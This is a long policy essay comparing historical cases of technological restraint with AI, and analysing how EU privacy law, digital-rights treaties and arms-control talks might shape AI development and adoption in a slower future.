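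Orders for nuclear reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which people often blame for the decline. Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978 and none in 1979, and cites inflation and slower growth in electricity demand as well as regulation. According to Hultman and Koomey (2013), 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Objection to nuclear power could still have been a cause, because the protests and stricter rules also came before the accident. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*.

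Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, tried to measure how much safety rules had contributed to rising construction costs. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the cost increase for one standard reactor design came from indirect expenses such as engineering services and site supervision. For the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor, they attribute roughly 30% of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. Another 30% came from redesign, which was partly for safety, and most of the rest from productivity that fell for other reasons. According to one set of interviews, workers were idle for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

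The containment building makes up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so these shares may not hold for the whole plant. Changing rules also caused some of the confusion on site, so the 30% is better read as a low estimate of what safety regulation cost.

In *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, Benson (2019) compared nuclear plants with coal plants to test whether environmental opposition raised the cost of nuclear power. In the 1960s and 1970s, American environmentalists fought nuclear power but often tolerated coal. If opposition raised costs, nuclear plants, but not coal plants, should have been more expensive in states with greener politics. Benson found this pattern, but he had no direct measure of local opposition and calls the evidence suggestive. He also describes how California banned new reactors. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so the state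 justified its ban by the unknown cost of storing waste. The ban would therefore count as a cost restriction if restrictions were classified by their official reasons.

Delays in licensing nuclear reactors may have had some benefit. *Three Essays on the Political Economy of Nuclear Power* reports that reactors that took longer to get an operating licence went on to have fewer minor safety incidents than comparable reactors.

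Some opposition to nuclear power also had commercial motives. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) finds that construction of nuclear plants fell after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mainly in democracies. Fossil-fuel companies donated more to members of Congress, and donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. British MPs sponsored by miners' unions also became more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues.

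France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, without a public or parliamentary debate, and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. Germany started no new reactors after 1982 and closed its last ones in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's reactors cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion.

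Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country had shut all four of its reactors by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94% of voters rejected a plan to build new ones. On 23 September 2026, the Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares for a return to nuclear power, as Zampano (2026) reports in *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*. The law does not yet authorise any reactors. The government supports the return partly because it expects data centres and other new users to need more electricity. Switzerland's parliament has also backed new plants, but voters are expected to have the final say, according to *Switzerland heading towards referendum on new nuclear power plants* (Euronews, 2026).

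Nobody has convincingly measured how much of the American nuclear slowdown was due to objections and how much to cost. Weak demand probably explains why utilities cancelled so many reactors so quickly in the 1970s, but not why reactors became so much more expensive in the United States than in South Korea. Regulation and the opposition behind it probably contributed a lot to that difference.

### Supersonic passenger flight

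In the 1960s Boeing, a British-French partnership and the Soviet Union were each developing supersonic airliners, which produce a sonic boom along their whole route. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City for about six months, causing about eight booms a day. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the noise. Congress ended funding for Boeing's airliner in March 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land.

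Airlines were already losing interest. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British-French aircraft, in January 1973, a few months before the ban took effect and before that autumn's rise in oil prices. Concorde burned about as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 with roughly four times as many seats. Only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for only seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since.

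The American ban did not apply over the oceans, and airlines didn't buy Concorde for those routes either, so cost was probably the bigger obstacle. But the ban also added to the cost of each aircraft, because without routes such as New York to Los Angeles, manufacturers had fewer potential buyers and had to spread development costs over fewer aircraft. The policy researchers Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond argued in 2016 that the ban had also held back the development of better supersonic aircraft. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban, which had been in place for 52 years.

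### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Nineteen European countries signed a ban in January 1998, Britain passed its own law in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against it, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

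Ethics and technical difficulty are hard to separate as causes of the early delay in human cloning. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the same method until 2018. A researcher who tried it on people in 1998 would have expected many miscarriages and sick infants, which was both an ethical reason to stop and a sign that the technique didn't work well. Ethical rules explain more of the delay since 2018. Demand has probably been low throughout.

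Heritable gene editing is a clearer case. In 2015, Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos in the laboratory. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it.

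Cost did not hold back embryo editing. He Jiankui worked with a small team, and when the American start-up Preventive set out to research embryo editing in 2025, it raised about $30 million. The hardware for one phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost more than 300 times as much. The rules against embryo editing have so far delayed births from edited embryos by at most about a decade, and part of that time would have gone on safety research anyway. They did not stop gene editing in general. In November 2023, Britain approved the first medicine based on the same technique, which treats inherited blood disorders with edits that patients cannot pass on to their children.

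### The same technology at another time

In the preprint *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it appears. They imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, about a decade earlier than they did. Germany and Japan might have pursued it during the Depression, before the wartime alliances existed. The bomb might have brought earlier and worse wars, or frightened governments into new diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't claim to know which. They recommend writing separate scenarios for AI and for society, then considering each AI scenario in several different societies.

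Nobody can test how history would have gone otherwise, but nuclear power offers some support for the argument that delaying a technology also changes the conditions in which it arrives. The 1973 oil crisis pushed France towards reactors, while American utilities were cutting their orders because electricity demand was growing more slowly. A slow-AI scenario that changes only a capability's arrival date therefore leaves out much of the delay's effect, because three years could bring a different government, a recession or a war.

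### What made restraint last

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect others. It has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* finds that social norms are strongest when regulators can enforce them. Regulators are blamed if something they approve goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval. A small scientific community can also hold back a field at an early stage. Geoengineering might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year for a thousandth of that cost, yet scientists and campaigners blocked even small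 experiments. But a norm that depends on a few respected people can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys a wider range of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. Restraint was easier when development took a long time, the benefits were uncertain and developers had nothing profitable to sell along the way. It was also easier when one institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

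Tolerable substitutes also seem to have helped slow these technologies. Countries without reactors burned coal and gas, passengers took slower aircraft, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited. The closest substitute for the next AI model is the current one. If existing models keep getting cheaper and more useful, as they do in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, voters and companies would give up less by accepting a halt to development.

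### What selection bias does to the list

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. He was looking for examples of restraint, so the count doesn't show how often it works. If all 160 were successes, the success rate would be 80% if societies had 200 serious opportunities to restrain a technology, but only about 3% if they had 5,000. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar complaint about Heninger's list, which leaves out failed attempts. The reader suspects that the failures mostly involved things that people could make cheaply and secretly.

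Maas points to a bias in the opposite direction. Historians remember the weapons that states built and forget the proposals they dropped, and many abandoned projects left no public record. People may also decide afterwards that a dropped technology could never have worked. Both biases can be present at once, so nobody knows whether the rate of restraint is higher or lower than the lists suggest.

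Researchers can also mistake the reason for a delay. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own research is whether anyone could have collected the benefits of the technologies it studied. Cleaner air from nuclear power, for example, is worth a great deal to the public but earns a utility very little. If nobody stood to profit from a technology, there was little temptation to pursue it.

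Countries can also later accept a technology they once rejected. In 2023 Heninger cited Italy as a country that had rejected nuclear power for decades, but three years later its parliament changed course. Most of his evidence is for pauses of about 50 years, and some technologies that look restrained today may be partway through a shorter delay.

### How AI compares

| | Nuclear power | Supersonic airliners | Cloning and heritable editing | Frontier AI |
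|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial reward | Large, but much of it goes to the public | Small | Small so far | Large, though revenue lags behind spending |
| Military value | High for reactors in submarines, low for power stations | High for fighters, low for airliners | Low | High |
| Ease of copying | Hard | Hard | Fairly easy for a skilled laboratory | Hard to train, easy to copy once trained |
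| Developers | A few reactor builders, many utilities | Three programmes | Many clinics and laboratories could try | A few companies |
| Visibility | Very high | Very high | Low until a birth | High for large data centres, low for the work inside them |

The biggest difference with AI is the commercial reward. A commenter on Heninger's essay argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, while a reactor takes far longer to pay back. Gartner's estimate of a $4.9 trillion revenue gap makes such a quick return less certain for the AI industry as a whole. Still, the temptation to develop AI has grown. When AI Impacts compared its cases with AI, it put annual AI funding at around $100 billion, and Gartner expects nearly ten times that in capital spending on data centres in 2026. AI developers also have no rival as powerful as the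 fossil-fuel industry that would profit from slowing them.

Military demand could keep AI development going after restraint slows civilian work. Air forces continued to buy supersonic fighters, and the US Navy continued to build reactors for submarines, long after the civilian versions had stalled. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses. But those uses make restraint harder, because a government that funds a model for logistics or medicine also gets a system its army can adapt. States have given up weapons before, as Maas's cases show, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty against developing biological weapons and kept developing them in secret.

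Heninger argues that governments can prevent an invention more easily than they can stop its spread. This fits AI well, because few companies can train a frontier model and a handful of firms supply the advanced chips, so a government has few organisations to regulate. Once someone publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough chips can run it. AI Impacts adds that nuclear risk grows roughly with the number of plants, so a policy that prevents most plants removes most of the danger. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping most developers would not be enough.

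Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a new model may look much like one updating a search engine. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers addressing this by having governments track chip production, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make training possible elsewhere. This approach depends on frontier training still needing many chips. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. Heninger expects algorithmic progress to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. That is plausible if the pause covers every leading country, but much less so if one of them keeps paying its researchers.

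## What would international privacy and digital-rights standards do in a slower future?

A limit on training runs would need new law almost everywhere, but most countries already have privacy laws that apply to AI companies. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, cite a count of 157 such countries in early 2022. *Digital rights* are human rights as they apply to data and automated systems, such as privacy, non-discrimination and the right to contest a decision. International standards on these rights govern what companies and officials may do to people, and hardly any limit how capable an AI system may become, so in a slower future they would mostly affect the adoption of AI. They could still affect its development by changing the cost and developers' access to data.

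### The instruments and their legal force

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It covers companies based in the EU and companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) cites a tracker that had counted 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion by April 2022.

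The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and works more like product-safety law. It bans a few uses and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Its most detailed requirements are for *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants, grade exams or help decide asylum claims. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most other attempts to govern AI.

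In July 2026 the EU amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The duties for high-risk AI will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, a year later than planned. The amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material.

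Convention 108, a 1981 treaty of the Council of Europe, protects personal data. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The treaty's modernised version, Convention 108+, sets clearer rules on sensitive data and transfers abroad, according to the National Centre for Personal Data Protection's *The Republic of Moldova has signed the instrument of ratification* (2026). Convention 108+ also gives people a right to learn the reasoning behind an automated decision about them.

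Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to take effect, and Moldova's in May 2026 was the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). In late November, the Dutch government's treaty database, in *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*, listed no further ratifications. Nine countries ratified between April and November 2023, but only three have since. At the recent pace of about one a year, the convention would take effect around 2030.

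The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is newer and further from taking effect. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* says the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

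Even when the treaty takes effect, each country can choose how to apply it to private companies. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's main obligations to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, so its ratification of the treaty probably adds few new duties for companies in Europe.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. In it, governments promise to protect human rights online and cooperate on data and AI, but the compact is not legally binding. It also led to a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments.

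| Instrument | Legal force in late 2026 | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Does not cover national security |
| AI Act | In force, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes |
| Convention 108+ | Not in force; 34 of 38 ratifications | Covers both, but allows exceptions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate |
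| Framework Convention on AI | Not in force; one of five ratifications | Countries may leave out national security; defence is outside its scope |
| Global Digital Compact | Not binding | The panel and dialogue deal only with non-military AI |

Convention 108+ is the strictest of the five on security agencies because it requires independent review of their data processing even where it allows exceptions, but it isn't in force. A government could therefore keep funding AI for its intelligence services while privacy rules slowed the civilian market. If anything restrained its military projects, it would be arms control.

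### Which duty applies at which stage

| Stage | Main duties in the EU | What they could slow |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The GDPR requires a lawful reason to use personal data, and stricter conditions for sensitive data such as health records | Access to Europeans' data |
| Training | The GDPR still applies to personal data in the training set. Under the AI Act, developers must summarise their training data and report models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Training on personal data; otherwise mostly extra paperwork |
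| Release | Under the AI Act, developers must assess the largest models for serious risks and show that high-risk systems meet its requirements | Launches in Europe |
| Use | High-risk systems need human oversight. The GDPR restricts important decisions made entirely by machine | Adoption in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing |
| Transfer abroad | The GDPR allows personal data to leave only with adequate protection | Use of data centres outside Europe |

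None of these duties caps the size of a training run. A developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold must file reports, run safety tests and meet security requirements, but if it complies, it can train a model a hundred times larger. The AI Act also exempts research and development on AI systems before they reach the market.

A privacy authority may do little to delay AI development even when it intervenes. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after giving users more information and control over their data. In June 2024, Meta postponed training on European users' public posts after Ireland's regulator objected. The delay lasted about 11 months, until May 2025, but it affected only one source of data, and Meta still released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 during that time.

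In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, advised that an authority could order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. For a frontier model, this could destroy an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even the threat might make developers more careful about data, although they could also respond by leaving Europeans' data out.

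Data protection authorities are still working out how older principles apply to language models. According to Moldova's National Centre for Personal Data Protection, the committee that oversees Convention 108 has discussed language models and standard contracts for sending data abroad under its 2026–2029 programme. If a finished model contains no personal data, the GDPR's transfer rules don't stop a company from moving it to another country.

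### What the GDPR did to apps and cloud computing

Janßen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%.

They reason that a developer launches an app when expected revenue exceeds the cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced advertising revenue, so some apps were no longer worth launching. Existing apps faced a smaller compliance cost, but their developers already knew how much each app earned and could withdraw the least profitable.

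Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, so fewer launches also meant fewer successes. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues used a market model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

Nearly all the evidence compares the store before and after the law, which is a weakness. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that the study has no control group and omits an important variable. They think other changes in the Play Store may better explain the disappearances, and that the study probably overestimates the GDPR's effect. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law applies to developers anywhere who process EU residents' data.

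An October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers offers some support for an effect, though probably not for its full size. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, but even so, one developer in seven removing an app suggests a much smaller loss than a third of all apps disappearing.

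Demirer and colleagues made a better comparison. They used a large cloud-computing company's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the United States. Their *difference-in-differences* method subtracts the change among the American firms from the change among the European ones, which removes trends common to both. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than they otherwise would have.

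They also estimated that data and computation are strong complements, meaning that a firm can't easily make up for missing data by computing more. The changes in firms' behaviour were consistent with a 22% rise in the cost of data, with the largest increase, 28%, for software firms.

The effect on total costs was much smaller. Data made up only 23% of what firms spent on data and computation together, and that combined cost rose by about 3.9%. Variable production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in other services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in these industries, that still comes to about €18 billion a year. The estimate leaves out the benefits of privacy and also lost innovation, which could make the true cost higher.

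### How far this applies to frontier models

The app study is more relevant to businesses that build products on AI than to the companies that train frontier models. Like an app developer, a small company deciding whether to launch an AI tutor can't be sure that revenue will cover legal costs. If many such companies gave up, people would have fewer AI products to choose from and frontier developers would lose some customers.

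The cloud study suggests that the direct effect on frontier developers would be small, because they are large and rely heavily on computation, and costs rose less for firms of both kinds. But Demirer and colleagues excluded multinationals and measured ordinary business data, such as customer records. Language models are trained largely on public text, code and material made for training, much of which isn't about any particular person.

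As a rough estimate, if data accounts for a tenth of a developer's costs and compute for the rest, a 22% rise in the cost of data would leave about 2.4% less compute on a fixed budget. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' trend, the developer would make up the difference in about a week. If spending is flat and compute grows only because chips improve 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be about three weeks.

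Even if privacy law doubled the cost of data, it would delay a developer by about one month on the fast trend and three and a half months on the slow one. The same compliance cost causes a longer delay in a slower future because the developer takes longer to regain the lost compute. But laws would have to be much stricter than the GDPR to delay frontier models by years through cost alone.

This calculation assumes that developers can still get the data if they pay more. Patel and Han found that better data improved training efficiency more than better models and methods did. If privacy law made the most useful data unavailable at any price, the delay could be much longer. That seems most likely for medical AI and personal assistants, and least likely for mathematics and coding, which account for much of the recent progress.

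### Standards as a brake

Rights standards could slow AI by making it more expensive to build and use. The clearest example is the AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover hiring, education, policing, welfare and other areas where Slow Burn's public is also uneasy about AI. A company that had to document its system, test it and arrange human oversight might decide that the savings didn't justify the work.

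In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to delay requirements that could have slowed AI development, before they had taken effect. The amending regulation cites late technical standards, countries' slowness in setting up their authorities, and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The European Commission's memorandum for the proposal also mentions competitiveness and lighter regulation. Companies have more time, but the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), advises them that the delay "does not materially reduce the work required".

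The timetable could also speed up some product launches and slow later upgrades. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can go on selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements.

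Whether governments would tighten privacy and digital-rights rules in a slower future depends on the reason for the slowdown. If investors had stopped paying for AI, governments would have even more reason than in 2026 to reduce companies' costs. If public opposition were the cause, voters would probably reward politicians for keeping the rules or adding to them.

Slower progress would also give regulators time to catch up. The EU postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems by 16 months. In that time, AI's time horizon would grow about 22-fold at the pace of November 2026, but only about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier. A technical standard written during a slow period is therefore less likely to be out of date when it takes effect.

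### Standards as a settlement

The same standards could speed up adoption if they made people more willing to accept AI. Patients might let a hospital use it if they knew that a doctor would review its decisions and that they could challenge mistakes. More use would bring developers more revenue, which could fund faster development.

*A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (Berjon, 2026) argues that good regulation is a precondition for competitiveness, because people and businesses invest more in markets where they understand the rules and can rely on protection and enforcement. This is plausible, but neither of the GDPR studies tests it, because they didn't measure trust. Europe's rules also haven't prevented distrust, though it might have been worse without them.

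The nudification ban comes closest to a settlement of this kind. It starts on 2 December 2026, according to Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. It covers apps made to produce nudified images and general-purpose systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation, the ban shouldn't stop developers from building the technical ability to generate or alter images. The ban gives victims more protection while restricting AI research very little, which helps explain why the EU could pass it in a law meant to lighten regulation.

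Postponing the high-risk duties weakens the settlement. Someone rejected by hiring software in 2027 will still have rights under the GDPR, but the system's maker may not yet have to meet the AI Act's standards for accuracy and human oversight. Once the duties apply, the use of AI in hiring and education should grow faster if protection makes people accept it, or slow down if the duties mainly hold back its use. December 2027 could usefully test this, although the rush to launch before the deadline would make the results harder to interpret.

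Proposed changes to the GDPR could do more damage to trust. They are part of a wider simplification package that its supporters expect to save €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). In October the EU's member states agreed on their position, which would make it easier to use personal data, including some sensitive data, for AI training. The European Parliament must still agree on its own before negotiations can begin. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes the plan as weakening data protection. netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study reached a similar conclusion about workers' data rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR to demand data that helped them defend their rights at work.

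International privacy and digital-rights standards would directly address complaints about discrimination, surveillance and unexplained decisions. They would do little for people who expect to lose their jobs, and even less for residents worried about a data centre's water use or people who fear an AI catastrophe.

### Standards as a shared rule

A strict country may lose AI companies to a more lenient one, but a shared standard gives them less reason to move. The EU gets part of this effect without a treaty by tying its rules to its market. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that the AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. An American developer that closed its Paris office would still have to comply unless it also gave up its European customers.

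The EU's market gives it more influence over products than over training. A company can train a model in Texas, sell it elsewhere first and deal with European law later, or decide not to release some features in Europe. The EU's influence would also decline if its market mattered less to AI companies. If money were tight, developers would be less willing to give up European customers, so the rules might have more force than during a boom.

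In the 2026 amendment, the EU relaxed its timetable partly out of concern for competitiveness, which would matter less if the United States and China had similar rules. The two Council of Europe treaties are too weak to provide such rules because neither is in force, China has signed neither, and the Framework Convention lets countries decide how far to bind private companies.

However, White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states rejected a Commission proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. Data outside that definition is not covered by the GDPR. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, calls the retreat from simplification a step in the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Europe's privacy campaigners are also unhappy with the Council's position, but for opposite reasons.

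Under the amendment, developers will also gain less by choosing an EU country with a lenient regulator, because the Commission's AI Office will supervise most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. But the AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers, and the regulation contains only a request that the Commission provide them.

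### Do these rules protect large companies?

Critics argue that privacy laws entrench large companies, because a big firm can spread the fixed costs of compliance over more customers. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. A start-up with $5 million would spend about a third of its money on compliance, whereas $70 million is less than 1% of the $10 billion that a large company might spend on hardware for one phase of a data centre.

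The cloud study found smaller increases in data costs for larger firms, and research it cites found that the GDPR increased concentration in online advertising. Large platforms have a further advantage in AI because they already have users. Meta can ask its users for permission to use their data or rely on its relationship with them, but a new developer may have to collect data from other websites, where its legal position is weaker.

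Defenders can reply that the effect may not last. Janßen and colleagues mention research finding that websites used fewer outside technology suppliers after the GDPR, but only temporarily. The EU has also tried to reduce the burden on smaller firms. The 2026 amendment extends simpler documentation, lower penalties and other relief to medium-sized companies that have outgrown the old limits. White & Case cautions that many of the underlying requirements remain.

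The critics' argument is weaker for frontier models, because the cost of compute already excludes almost everyone, and the AI Act's extra duties for the most powerful general-purpose models fall on the few developers that can afford to train them. The rules are more likely to reduce competition among the companies that adapt these models for schools, clinics and employers.

If cost slowed AI development, those smaller companies would have less money. Some would fail whatever the law required, and their customers would probably move to the large developers. Regulators who wanted to preserve competition could offer standard documents, cheap testing and early advice without removing the rights of the people affected. Delaying the rules for everyone is easier, but it gives large companies such as Google the same relief as small ones.

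## What would arms-control arrangements do in a slower future?

Most privacy and digital-rights rules exempt armed forces and intelligence agencies, so arms control is the main way to restrain military AI. An arms-control agreement can limit how armed forces use AI, for example by forbidding machines to choose whom to kill. It can also limit development by stopping companies and governments from building systems above a certain size or capability. Governments have discussed limits on use for more than ten years and agreed on a few non-binding ones. The United States and China have not accepted any limits on development, so we know about such limits only from scenarios and proposals.

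### Autonomous weapons

An *autonomous weapon* identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons.

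Governments did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and by the last morning it had been replaced with "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions or restrictions had been removed, as Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A group of experts will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward",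 while the Red Cross regretted it.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though JURIST describes them as supporting one or being open to it. These states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in the 1990s. The 1997 landmine treaty has more than 160 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. They could also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

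Even a strict treaty of this kind need not slow civilian AI, because it would apply to what a weapon does. Software that helps a tractor recognise obstacles would remain legal even if a similar program could guide a drone. Similarly, a 1995 protocol to the convention bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, but surgeons and surveyors still use lasers. China made the distinction explicit in 2018, when it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

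The same distinction makes the rule hard to enforce. The only difference between a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which an inspector can't see from outside and an army can change in wartime. After an attack, investigators might learn what happened if the drone's records survive and its owner hands them over.

Limits on use would still matter if AI progress slowed, because autonomous weapons need far less capable AI than automated research does. In GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, AI transforms warfare even though progress in capability has slowed. A shortage of commercial funding could also make military contracts more important to developers, and more of the remaining work might go into weapons.

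### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and both governments published statements affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statements are not a treaty and do not provide for inspections.

They also place no burden on civilian developers, because they cover one decision that a handful of people can make. But AI can influence that decision without making it. If a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning, and the only evidence is an AI system's judgement that missiles are on the way, the president has formal control but little basis for disagreeing. A stronger rule would also cover the systems that detect attacks and advise leaders, and it would still affect only military suppliers.

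Trump and Xi seem to have widened the principle two years later. On 20 November, after their meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more decisions than the Lima statements, but "involved" could mean much less than "in control". The morning after Bessent's statement, the United States and Russia got a text in Geneva that committed nobody to binding rules on autonomous weapons. The American government was apparently willing to endorse human involvement as a principle, but not to negotiate a law that required it.

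### The latest talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 Bessent proposed that the United States and China warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American limits on chip exports to China. Trump and Xi agreed to the warning channel at the White House later that month. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November.

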